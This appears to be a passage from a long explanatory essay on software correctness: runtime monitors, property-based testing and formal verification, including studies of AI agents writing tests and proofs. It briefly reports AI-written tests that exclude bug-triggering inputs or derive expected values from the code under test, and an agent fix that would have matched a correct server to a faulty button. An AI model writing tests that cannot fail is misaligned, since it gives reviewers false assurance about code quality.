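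In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later made the distinction exact. If an execution breaks a safety property, some finite part of its trace shows the violation. No finite trace can break a liveness property, because every finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies it. They also proved that every property of single traces combines a safety property with a liveness property. In the C++ example, the safety part forbids starting a thread before initialisation, and the liveness part requires initialisation to finish eventually.

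A deadline turns the rule about reset requests into a safety property. If the site must answer within 60 seconds and a request from 12:00:00 has no answer by 12:01:00, the site has broken the rule whatever it does next. The monitor needs a timer to detect this, because otherwise it would do nothing until another event arrived. The deadline also changes the requirement, since an answer after 61 seconds satisfies the original rule but breaks the new one. The person who approved the original rule therefore has to approve the 60-second limit too.

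A monitor can at least confirm some liveness properties, such as "the site eventually answers this request", which it confirms when the answer arrives. But it can neither confirm nor refute "infinitely often p", written `G F p`. If p is "the server makes a backup", a server that has made a thousand backups may never make another, and one that has made none for a year may start tomorrow and keep making them forever.

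In 2006 Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks defined a rule as non-monitorable after a given trace if no continuation can produce a verdict. Bauer and colleagues call a rule monitorable only if a verdict remains possible after every trace. A weaker definition, which *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) also discusses, requires only that some trace can produce a verdict. For example, the rule "the second event is a login, or the server makes backups infinitely often" meets the weaker definition but not the stricter one. A login as the second event satisfies the rule immediately, but after any other second event the monitor can never reach a verdict.

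This problem is common. When Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a collection of real specifications, 43 of the monitors consisted of a single state that was permanently undecided. (Another passage in their paper gives the number as 44.)

A proof can establish a liveness property because it covers infinite executions. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and Szilágyi, 2026) uses language models to translate designs from TLA+, a specification language popular for distributed systems, into the verifier Verus. It has produced machine-checked proofs of both safety and liveness properties. TLA+ itself cannot detect when the software drifts from the design, so a team could prove that its design answers every request and still want a monitor to check that the live site answers each one by a deadline.

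### Detecting a violation and blocking it

In the password example, the monitor raises its alarm after the site has accepted the thief's request. To block the request, the site would have to send it to the monitor first and wait for the result. A bug in the monitor could then lock out legitimate users.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows which rules a monitor can enforce by stopping a program just before a violation. One example rule forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it stops the program if it tries to send a message in the second state.

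Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, because they have information only about what the program has done so far and must reject a bad execution after a finite number of steps. They can't enforce even all safety properties. If a program must answer the user within 60 seconds, a monitor can detect a missed deadline but can't prevent it, because it can't stop time, and stopping the program doesn't produce an answer.

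A monitor that can delay or insert actions can enforce more rules than one that can only stop the program. Suppose a customer must never pay for something the seller doesn't deliver. If payment normally comes first, a monitor that can only stop the program has to block every payment, because delivery might not follow. A monitor that can delay actions could hold the payment until the seller delivers.

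### Rules that compare several runs

Password-reset pages can leak information through replies that look harmless. If a page replies "We have sent you a link" to a registered email address but "No such account" to an unregistered one, anyone can use it to find out who has an account.

The rule here is that secret data must not influence public output. In this case the secret is whether the address has an account, and the public output is the reply. A simplified version for a program without random behaviour is

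`for all runs t, u: if public_inputs(t) = public_inputs(u), then public_outputs(t) = public_outputs(u)`

A single trace can't settle this because it contains only one of the two replies. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a requirement on a system's whole set of executions. A limit on mean response time is another example when it applies across all runs. If 99 runs have a mean of 0.5 seconds, one has a mean of 10 seconds, and all contain the same number of requests, the overall mean is 0.595 seconds. The system therefore meets a one-second limit across all runs, although the slow run would break that limit if it applied to each run separately.

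A monitor for a hyperproperty has to compare traces, so *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) defines an observation as a finite set of finite traces. For the reset page, a tester could submit the same address twice, once when it has an account and once when it does not, and compare the replies. Different replies would expose a leak, but identical replies would not rule out a leak for some other address.

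Narrowing what a program can do can also make it break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing unpredictably. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the original couldn't do, yet it breaks the rule. This can't happen with a rule about single traces, because removing traces never adds a bad one.

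Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule that applies to each run. The ban on sending messages after reading a file is one such rule, though it also blocks harmless messages. The reset page could always reply "If this address has an account, we have sent a link", which an ordinary assertion can check. But the page may take longer to reply when it sends an email, so the rule has to cover timing as well as the text.

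### Overhead, missing events and clocks

Monitoring can be slow. Guan and Legunsen (2024), in *An In-Depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing*, checked the tests of 1,544 Java projects against 160 rules about the correct use of Java's standard library. With monitoring, tests took 7.9 times as long in the median project and 23.6 times as long on average. Monitoring added less than 12.48 seconds in 40.9% of the projects, a delay earlier researchers had considered acceptable, but it added 28.7 hours in one project.

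Instrumentation took up 60.5% of the total time, but a live system has to do it only once, when it starts. Only 0.13% of the traces were unique. Repeated traces can't reveal new bugs during testing, but on a live site any repeat of event 6 could come from another thief.

Shen and colleagues measured similar overhead for Python. When PyMOP monitored 73 rules at once across 1,463 projects, its fastest algorithm multiplied the running time by a median of 5.78 and a mean of 12.33. The password monitor should add far less overhead, because it handles only a few kinds of event and looks up one table entry per machine.

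A monitor can report a violation where there is no bug. Shen and colleagues inspected 240 of the violations that PyMOP reported and classified 121 as bugs and 103 (42.9%) as false alarms. The other 16 were too difficult to judge. People had written the rules by hand, mostly from official documentation, and some false alarms arose because a rule was too strict or ruled out legitimate uses. Others arose because PyMOP missed events, such as file accesses inside an external library.

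Missing events can also hide violations. Suppose support staff can reset a password by editing the database directly, and nobody has instrumented that route. The machine for session A never receives event 3, so it stays in *current* and accepts event 6 without raising an alarm.

When a system runs on several computers, the monitor may receive every event but put them in the wrong order. Suppose the account server records a reset at 12:00:00.0, and a web server accepts a request from session A 0.4 seconds later. If the web server's clock is one second slow, the request is stamped 11:59:59.4. A monitor that sorts events by timestamp puts the request before the reset and misses the violation. A fast clock can cause the opposite error, a false alarm about a request that came just before the reset.

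One way to avoid clocks is to give the account a counter that goes up by one at each password reset. Each session stores the counter's value from when it opened, and the site accepts a request only if that value matches the account's current one. This turns the temporal rule into an ordinary precondition, because the program now stores the relevant history. However, the new value might take 0.2 seconds to reach every web server, and a server may accept an old session's request in the meantime. Somebody has to decide whether "after a password reset" begins when the account server records the reset or when every web server has received it.

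### When a language model writes the rule

Even experts can struggle to read short temporal formulas, so researchers are trying to generate them from ordinary English. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) uses language models to break software requirements into parts and translate them into LTL. *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with symbolic reasoning.

A small slip can ruin a temporal formula. Suppose a model translates the password rule as

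`G (reset → F ¬accept)`

Only one letter has changed, but the formula now requires only that the site is not accepting a request at the reset or at some later moment. If events arrive one at a time, the site is not accepting a request at the reset itself, so every trace satisfies the formula. A tool can catch this mistake automatically by building the monitor and finding that no path leads to *violated*. The same test flags "every reset request is eventually answered", because its monitor has no such path either.

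But suppose the model writes the correct formula and applies it to the whole account instead of each session. The monitor can now reach *violated*, so it passes the automatic test, yet it would raise an alarm about the owner at event 5. Running it on the six-event trace reveals the mistake even to a person who can't read LTL, because they can see that the owner has just logged in with the new password and should not be locked out.

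## What does property-based testing add, and what does it miss?

Assertions and monitors check only the executions that happen. Property-based testing creates more executions to check. A programmer states a general rule, and a tool runs the code on many generated inputs and checks each result against the rule.

Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell. Many other languages now have similar tools, and Python's most popular one is Hypothesis. This is a Hypothesis test for the duplicate-removal function:

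```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_remove_duplicates(numbers):
    counts = Counter(numbers)
    result = remove_duplicates(numbers)
    assert set(result) == {x for x in counts if counts[x] == 1}
```

The `@given` line names the generator, which produces the inputs, here lists of integers. The last line is the property, the rule that every result must satisfy, which here is the function's contract. The test counts the numbers before it calls the function, so overwriting the input can't hide a mistake. Hypothesis tries 100 lists by default.

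Suppose the code under test is the one-line function that wrongly keeps one copy of each number, and it fails on [7, −31, 7, 204]. Real failing inputs are often much longer and hard to read, so Hypothesis shrinks them. It tries simpler versions of the input and keeps those that still fail:

| Simpler list | Test | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| [7, 7, 204] | fails | keeps it |
| [7, 7] | fails | keeps it |
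| [7] | passes | goes back to [7, 7] |
| [0, 7] | passes | goes back to [7, 7] |
| [0, 0] | fails | keeps it and reports it |

The report shows that the function returns [0] for [0, 0] when the programmer wanted an empty list, so even someone who has never read the code can see what went wrong.

*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a property-based test as an approximation, because the property is a claim about every valid input but the test checks only a sample.

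### Four kinds of property

A programmer who has no complete contract can still find rules to test. Four kinds are common:

- A *round trip* converts a value and converts it back: `assert decode(encode(x)) == x`
- An *invariant*, in this setting, is a condition that every result must satisfy: `assert set(remove_duplicates(x)) <= set(x)`
- A *comparison with a simple model* uses a second program that is slower but easier to trust: `assert remove_duplicates(x) == [v for v in x if x.count(v) == 1]`
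- A *relation between two runs*, also called a metamorphic property, compares the outputs for related inputs: `assert set(remove_duplicates(x[::-1])) == set(remove_duplicates(x))`

The invariant requires every number in the result to come from the input. The last property requires a reversed list to give the same set of numbers. A correct function satisfies both, but so does the keep-one-copy function, on every possible list. Of the three properties that mention `remove_duplicates`, only the comparison with a model catches the error. The model is also stricter than the contract because it specifies the order of the result.

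Round trips have a blind spot as well. If `encode` and `decode` both return their input unchanged, the test always passes.

Relations between the outputs of several runs are most useful when nobody knows the right answer in advance. For example, sin(π − x) should equal sin(x), apart from rounding, so a tester can check a sine function by comparing the two results without knowing the correct value.

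### The odds of missing a fault

Suppose a fault appears on a fraction p of the generated inputs. One input misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all miss it with probability

`(1 − p)^n`

If each generated input has a 0.001 chance of triggering a fault, the 100 inputs that Hypothesis tries by default would miss the fault about 90% of the time, and 1,000 inputs would miss it about 37% of the time. Reducing the chance of a miss to 1% takes about 4,600 inputs.

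The value of p depends on the generator as well as the code. The keep-one-copy function fails only on lists with a repeated number. Suppose the generator draws five integers uniformly from a range of two billion values. Each of the ten pairs in a list has a one in two billion chance of matching, so about 5 lists in a billion contain a repeat. The wrong function would almost certainly pass a million such tests.

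Now suppose the generator draws the five integers from 0 to 9. The chance that all five differ is

`10/10 × 9/10 × 8/10 × 7/10 × 6/10 = 0.3024`

About 70% of the lists contain a repeat, so the chance that ten lists in a row miss the fault is about 6 in a million.

Real tools bias their generators for this reason. QuickCheck starts with small values and allows larger ones later in the run. When its size setting is 10, it draws integers between −10 and 10, and a list of five contains a repeat about 40% of the time. At size 50, this falls to about 10%. Naziri and colleagues point out that Hypothesis's standard generator for lists of integers also produces empty lists and lists with duplicates.

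Generators with these biases can still miss faults. If the account has enough money, a generator that draws amounts from 1 to 100 never triggers the unwanted charge in `withdraw`, while one that draws from 1 to 1,000 triggers it with nine inputs out of ten.

A tester can also reduce p to zero by accident. Hypothesis's `assume` function discards inputs that don't meet a condition. Adding `assume(len(set(numbers)) == len(numbers))` to the test above would discard every list with a repeat, so the wrong function would always pass.

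AI agents also write property-based tests that exclude the inputs that would reveal a bug. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked language models to find them with Hypothesis, using the libraries' documentation. In a sample of the models' failures, 31% came from an `assume` that discarded the inputs that triggered the bug, and another 31% came from a generator whose range didn't include them.

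Longer runs seem to help less than better generators. *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025) measured how many inputs property-based tests need to detect mutants. Of the mutants that the tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. If each input had only a 0.1% chance of revealing any given mutant, 20 inputs would reveal only about 2% of the mutants. So the faults that property-based tests find are mostly ones that their generators trigger often.

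Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests execute, is a poor guide to a generator's quality. Running the keep-one-copy function on any list executes all of its code, even if the list contains no repeats. *Etna* (2026), a platform for comparing generators, therefore scores them by how many planted faults they find.

### Contracts as oracles

In a property-based test, a contract's precondition determines which inputs are valid, and the test checks the results against the postcondition. For `withdraw`, the generator has to choose the amount and the balance together or discard invalid pairs, because a failure on an invalid pair is a false alarm.

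A monitor can be the oracle when the rule concerns the order of events. Suppose a website wrongly accepts requests from old sessions after a password reset. A test opens one session and then generates five events, each equally likely to be a reset or a request from that session. There are 32 possible sequences, and the fault stays hidden only in the 6 where no request follows a reset. In the other 26, or 81%, the monitor returns *violated*. With two events, only one sequence in four would expose the fault.

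However good the generator is, the test can find only behavior that the contract forbids. *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues, 2012) measured how much this matters, using 21 classes from EiffelBase, a library of lists, trees and other data structures that Eiffel programmers had used for over 20 years. The library already had ordinary contracts, but the researchers wrote much more complete postconditions and invariants without changing the code.

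The AutoTest tool then called the library's functions at random, using the preconditions to choose valid calls and the other contracts to judge the results. Across both versions, it ran for 1,680 hours and generated nearly 87 million test cases. It found 48 real faults with the ordinary contracts and 103 with the strong ones. The ordinary contracts could not have detected 62 of those 103. Eiffel's developers confirmed 107 of the 110 different faults as bugs to fix.

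One of these faults was in `merge_right`, a function that inserts one list into another after a chosen position. Inserting u·n before the first letter of f·o·l·d should give u·n·f·o·l·d, but the function returned f·u·n·o·l·d. The ordinary postcondition still held because it required only that the lengths add up and the position stay the same. The wrong output violated the strong postcondition, which specified the whole resulting sequence.

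More testing time didn't make up for weaker contracts. In nearly every class where the tool found faults, a typical session with strong contracts found more faults within 20 minutes than a session with ordinary contracts found in 80. Writing the strong contracts took one person about five weeks, and the ratio of specification to code rose from 0.20 to 0.46. The effort was worthwhile, but data structures are unusually easy to describe exactly, and a strong contract for a shopping website would be harder to write.

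The duplicate-removal contract has a weakness of the same kind. For the input [1,2,3,2,4] it accepts the result [1,3,4,4], because a set ignores how often a number occurs. A function that returned every correct number twice would pass any number of generated tests. Comparing sorted lists instead of sets fixes this:

```python
assert sorted(result) == sorted(x for x in counts if counts[x] == 1)
```

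### When the expected answer comes from the code

A property can look strict and still be unable to fail. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) describes an air traffic control simulator in which a waiting aircraft flies an oval holding pattern. A test checks that the pattern's width is within 6% of the correct value. The test calculates that value by calling the simulator's own function for the aircraft's turning radius, at whatever speed the aircraft is flying.

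One mutant changes the speed from 230 knots to 200. The radius is proportional to the square of the speed, so the pattern shrinks to (200/230)² = 76% of its proper size. The test still passes for every input it can generate, because the same wrong speed also shrinks the expected width.

When Canedo took the expected values from published flight procedures instead, the test caught 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the simulator. Before the change, 12 sets of property-based tests had caught only 3 mutants out of 366 that the hand-written tests missed. These results come from one program whose developer wrote both kinds of test. But the mistake is easy to make in other programs too, and an AI agent that reads the code before it writes the tests may be especially prone to it.

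### AI agents that write the tests

Property-based testing has never been as popular as testing with chosen examples, partly because people find it hard to think of good properties. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gives that job to an AI agent. The agent reads a Python module and its documentation, proposes properties, tests them with Hypothesis, and decides whether each failure is a real bug.

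The researchers ran it on 933 modules from 100 packages, using Claude Opus 4.1, and it produced 984 bug reports. They reviewed 50 and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Of the 21 reports that ranked highest in another scoring round, 18 were valid.

One bug was in a package for Amazon's cloud service, in a function that should split a dictionary into chunks. The agent tested whether the chunks could be recombined into the original. They couldn't, because the function kept returning the first chunk. The package's maintainers accepted a fix. In another case, the agent expected a function that calculates the date of Easter to return a Sunday. The maintainers replied that it was meant to return other weekdays too, because it supports different calendar systems.

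Each report cost $5.56, which the researchers convert to $9.93 per valid bug. The real cost per valid bug may be higher, because they drew their sample from the 80% of reports that a model had scored highest.

Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent with newer models on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's. By the time of publication, maintainers had confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and rejected 3. This is better evidence than the earlier review because the programs' own maintainers judged the reports.

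Most of these bugs caused wrong results, whereas fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs, are mainly used to find crashes. On two compilers, two specialised fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes and the agent found 4, with no overlap.

Writing a contract first can help an agent even if it then tests only examples it chooses. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) compared two agents on 90 past bugs from Google's production software. One wrote ordinary unit tests directly. The other first wrote the preconditions and postconditions it inferred, in English, and then its tests. Both used the same model and saw only the corrected code. A test suite counted as detecting a bug if it passed on the corrected code and failed on the buggy version.

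Over five attempts, the agent that wrote contracts detected 63.2% of the bugs, compared with 53.4% for the agent that didn't. With a single attempt, the gap was 4.2 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Writing contracts used 38% more tokens. When the inferred contract included the condition that the bug violated, 54.9% of attempts detected the bug, compared with 19.4% when it didn't.

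The agents inferred the contracts from code that someone had already fixed, an advantage they wouldn't have with new code. An agent that infers a contract from faulty code may write the fault into the contract. In 110 attempts, the contract was right but the tests still missed the bug. The test inputs were too simple in 37 of these, and generated inputs might help there.

### Properties or examples for AI-written code?

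Ravi and Coblenz found that the average property-based test detects about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test. But according to Canedo's summary, unit tests across the study's 40 projects detected 1,365 of the 1,610 mutants that either kind caught, and property-based tests detected 467. Unit tests presumably caught more in total because the projects had far more of them. The property-based tests still caught 245 mutants that the unit tests missed.

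People wrote most of that code. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, compared the methods on 30 faulty functions that AI had written from short requests. The requests left out some of the rules, such as what to do with invalid input. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had also written some of the functions, then wrote the tests:

| Kind of test | Faulty functions detected |
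|---|---|
| Examples | 0 of 30 |
| Twice as many examples | 3 of 30 |
| Examples, with instructions to try edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| Property-based tests | 28 of 30 |
| Examples, one for each rule in a full specification | 30 of 30 |

Property-based tests did much better than example-based tests when both were based on the short request, but example-based tests did even better when the model had the full rules. Two of the 15 sets of property-based tests rejected correct code because the model had invented a rule that the Roman numeral IIII must cause an error.

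The experiment didn't combine the full rules with generated inputs, but one of its other tasks suggests this would help. In that task, a rule required a size of at least 1, so the model tested a size of 0, which the function correctly rejected. The bug appeared only at −1, which a generator of integers below 1 would have reached quickly.

*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka and Tanaka, 2025), a smaller comparison, also found that the methods complement each other. On 16 programming problems with faulty solutions, each method detected 11 of the faults, and together they detected 13.

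Results are much worse for harder faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that model-written tests detected at most about 30% of the faults in AI-written code, even when the models had a specification and inputs that triggered the faults. The researchers had kept only the most challenging faults, which probably explains much of the difference from Haeri and Ghelichi's results.

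An agent's instructions can matter as much as the method. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% of the bugs planted by Jing and colleagues when instructed to write property-based tests for the whole documentation. It found only 39% when instructed to write a test that failed, and usually stopped after finding one bug. Grok 4.1 Fast found fewer bugs with the property-based prompt, 42% compared with 50%.

In the largest comparison on complete AI-built applications, *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested two sources of properties on 25 applications that AI agents had built from written product requirements. One testing agent took its properties from the code. The other wrote its properties after reading the requirements, before looking at the code for inputs that might break them.

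Two agents, one deriving properties from requirements and the other from code, found 169 likely bugs in total. Both found 70 of these, while the requirements-based agent alone found 56 and the code-based agent alone found 43. A language model judged which failures were real bugs, and people who checked a sample of 25 agreed with it every time. The requirements-based agent needed 566 tests and the code-based agent needed 1,384. The agents' prompts also differed, so the source of the properties may not fully explain the difference in results.

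The code-based agent was better at finding crashes caused by malformed input, while the requirements-based agent found more violations of the requirements. In a photo-sharing application, for example, following a public account was supposed to take effect immediately. The requirements-based agent tested this for six possible histories between two users and found one failure. When the first user had asked to follow the account while it was private and it had since become public, the request stayed pending.

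The code-based and requirements-based agents both found the same bug in a chat application. The requirements allowed members with removal permission to remove someone of equal rank. The server followed this rule, but the code that decided whether to show the "remove" button did not. The code-based agent's test required only that the two agree, and its suggested fix would have changed the server to match the faulty button. The requirements-based agent correctly left the server unchanged.

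## What does formal verification prove, and what does it take on trust?

Formal verification covers all the inputs that a function's precondition allows, whereas property-based testing only samples them. The computer turns the code and its contract into formulas and tries to prove each one, without running the code.

### From a function to a formula

The contract for `withdraw` requires the balance to fall by exactly the amount withdrawn, but the code takes 2 more when the amount is over 100. A verifier such as Dafny would follow each path through the function and express the final balance in terms of the starting one. For amounts over 100, the final balance is `balance − amount − 2`. Otherwise it is `balance − amount`. The verifier then generates a verification condition for each path, a formula that must be true if the code is correct:

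```
if 0 < amount ≤ balance and amount ≤ 100,
   then balance − amount = balance − amount

if 0 < amount ≤ balance and amount > 100,
   then balance − amount − 2 = balance − amount
```

The first line of each comes from the precondition and the path, and the second from the postcondition.

The verifier passes these formulas to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are rules about things like integers and arrays.) To prove a condition, the verifier gives the solver the condition's negation. If no values make the negation true, the condition holds for all values. The first condition passes this way. The second fails because it is false when the amount and the balance are both 101.

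Sometimes the solver runs out of time, for example on formulas about every element of a list or products of unknown numbers. The verifier then rejects a program that may be correct, so a failed proof is weaker evidence of a bug than a failed test is.

### Finding the largest number in a list

`withdraw` has only two paths, but a loop can run any number of times, so a verifier can't list every path through it. The programmer has to supply a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and after every pass. This Dafny function finds the largest number in a non-empty list:

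```dafny
method Max(numbers: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
    requires |numbers| > 0
    ensures m in numbers
    ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |numbers| ==> numbers[k] <= m
{
    m := numbers[0];
    var i := 1;
    while i < |numbers|
        invariant 1 <= i <= |numbers|
        invariant m in numbers
        invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> numbers[k] <= m
        decreases |numbers| - i
    {
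        if numbers[i] > m { m := numbers[i]; }
        i := i + 1;
    }
}
```

In Dafny, `|numbers|` is the length of the list, shortened to n here, and positions start at 0. The contract is the `requires` line and the two `ensures` lines. If the list has at least one element, the result m must be in the list and no element may be larger than m.

The three `invariant` lines together state that i is between 1 and n, that m is in the list, and that m is at least as large as each of the first i elements. For the list [3,8,5], the values are:

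| | i | m | First i elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the loop | 1 | 3 | [3] |
| after the first pass | 2 | 8 | [3,8] |
| after the second pass | 3 | 8 | [3,8,5] |

One example isn't a proof, so the verifier has to show that the invariant holds for every list. Before the first pass, i is 1 and m is the first element. The precondition guarantees that the list has a first element, so i is between 1 and n, and m is in the list. The first i elements are just that one element, which equals m.

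Now suppose the invariant is true at the start of a pass and i is less than n. The pass compares m with a new element, `numbers[i]`. If the new element is larger, it becomes m, and it is also larger than everything before it. If it isn't larger, m stays the same. Either way, m is in the list and is at least as large as the first i + 1 elements. The pass then adds 1 to i, which makes the invariant true again, and i is still at most n because it was less than n before. If `Inv(i, m)` stands for the whole invariant, the verification conditions for this step are:

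```
if Inv(i, m) and i < n and numbers[i] > m, then Inv(i + 1, numbers[i])
if Inv(i, m) and i < n and numbers[i] ≤ m, then Inv(i + 1, m)
```

The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. Since the invariant keeps i at or below n, i must then equal n, so the first i elements are the whole list. This gives the second postcondition. The first postcondition is already part of the invariant.

The argument so far would still work if the programmer forgot the line `i := i + 1`. The invariant would stay true on every pass, but the loop would never end for a list of two or more numbers. Hoare's division program also loops forever when the divisor is 0, even though its proof holds. To prove that a loop ends, Dafny uses the `decreases` line, which names a quantity that must get smaller on each pass and can't go below zero. Here it is n − i, which starts at n − 1 and falls by 1 each time, so the loop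 ends after n − 1 passes. Without `i := i + 1`, the quantity would stay the same and Dafny would reject the function.

Dafny would also reject the function if the programmer deleted `invariant m in numbers`, even though the code would still be correct. To check what is true after a loop, the verifier uses only the loop's invariants and the fact that the loop has stopped. For [3,8,5], a result of 100 satisfies the remaining invariants, so the verifier can't rule it out.

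Finding invariants is a large part of the work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that they require knowledge of logic that most developers have never needed, and presents dafny-annotator, a tool that uses language models to add them. A model can safely do this because Dafny has to prove the invariants too. A wrong invariant makes the proof fail, but it can't make a wrong program pass. A person who wants to know what Dafny has proved about `Max` therefore needs to read only the three lines of the contract, not the invariants.

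### Proof assistants

A Dafny proof depends on two large programs, the verifier that generates the verification conditions and the solver that checks them. A bug in either could allow a faulty program to pass verification.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) rely on much less code. A proof is written as a series of steps, such as "use induction on the length of the list". A small program called the kernel checks every inference, whether the steps came from a person, an automatic tool or a language model. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models because the kernel rejects any hallucinated step and the model has to try again.

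Users still have to trust the kernel and any axioms, which are statements the kernel accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation's review of one Lean project lists the axioms separately from the proved theorems. This matters because a programmer could declare "`Max` is correct" as an axiom and the kernel would accept it. Dafny's `assume` statement creates the same risk.

Until recently, the main drawback of proof assistants was the labour they required. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, took 6 person-years and are eight times as long as the compiler. Those for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 22 person-years. In late 2026, two projects used AI to write much longer proofs in weeks.

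### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

A fuzz test is a short program that takes a string of bytes, such as the contents of a file, and passes it to a library. A fuzzer runs the test on millions of byte strings and reports any that cause a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude turned such tests into theorems and proved them. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs cover 239 entry points (the functions where fuzz tests begin) in 123 libraries.

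A fuzz test passes if nothing goes wrong on the inputs that the fuzzer tries. The corresponding theorem covers every input up to a limit:

```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
   every run of the program exits normally,
   with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion
```

A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory that the program may use, and attackers can often exploit such errors. A 64 MB input has 512 million bits, so there are about 2^(512 million) possible inputs of that size, and a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

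Starting from fuzz tests avoids much of the difficulty of writing a specification, because the tests already exist and almost nobody wants a library to crash. But the resulting property is weak, since a library that ignored its input and returned nothing would satisfy it. The property is stronger if a fuzz test contains its own assertions. For example, if a test checks a round trip, the theorem covers that too.

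Claude proved these theorems about compiled programs, the machine instructions a processor executes, rather than about source code. The proofs use a formal model of RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. The model describes how each instruction changes the processor's state and memory, and how Linux responds to a program's requests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each program runs as a single thread with a fixed memory budget and has its libraries built in. The work took a few weeks.

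*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs in its headline. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), an article on a Russian technology news site. Nobody has to read these lines, because Rocq's kernel checks them.

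The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a reserved block of memory) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. An attempted proof can expose a bug when one of its conditions is false for some input, as the second condition for `withdraw` was for an amount of 101. Claude wrote patches for the bugs it found. If a proof depends on a patch, it covers the patched code and not the version people had already installed.

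Two of Anthropic's proofs covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The proof takes that description on trust, and it could be wrong, so the researchers tested it by running more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs and differed for roughly 850. OpenNET describes the differences as known edge cases.

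The no-crash theorems don't cover multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at startup, or faulty hardware. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on other types of processor, with a different version of the C standard library, and load them at startup. The program on a typical user's computer may therefore contain different instructions from the verified one, even if both come from the same source code. Anthropic is publishing many of the proofs, the specifications it couldn't prove, and parts of the trusted base so that others can check them.

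### The proofs about Signal

Three weeks later, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced AlphaProof Code, a Google DeepMind system. Its AI agents had proved security properties of code from Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Unlike the no-crash theorems, these properties describe what the software is for.

The technical report, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, lists four of them:

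- *Handshake secrecy*: someone who intercepts the messages that set up a conversation can't learn the secret key they establish.
- *Authentication*: a message that appears to come from a contact really does come from that contact.
- *Forward secrecy*: someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security*: after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the two phones have exchanged fresh keys.

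Earlier researchers had proved such properties about designs for secure messaging. A program can still leak messages if a programmer implements a sound design incorrectly. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect these guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

The agents verified only part of libsignal, the library that implements Signal's protocol, rather than the whole app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the researchers linked libsignal to a small command-line program that sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages, then compiled the result for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. The proofs exclude key generation. If a phone generated keys that an attacker could guess, the attacker could read its messages without contradicting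 any of the theorems.

The proofs also need assumptions about the cryptography. A symbolic proof assumes that the cryptography is perfect, so an attacker can intercept, copy and rearrange encrypted messages but can't read one without the right key. A computational proof more realistically treats the attacker as a program with limited computing power. It shows that the attacker will almost certainly fail if the basic building blocks, such as the encryption method, are hard to break.

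Chaudhuri and colleagues used both computational and symbolic proofs. The computational proofs cover message confidentiality, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security against attackers with ordinary computers. A separate symbolic proof covers handshake secrecy against a future attacker with a quantum computer. If someone found a quick way to break one of the cryptographic building blocks, the theorems would remain true but would no longer protect anyone who relied on that building block.

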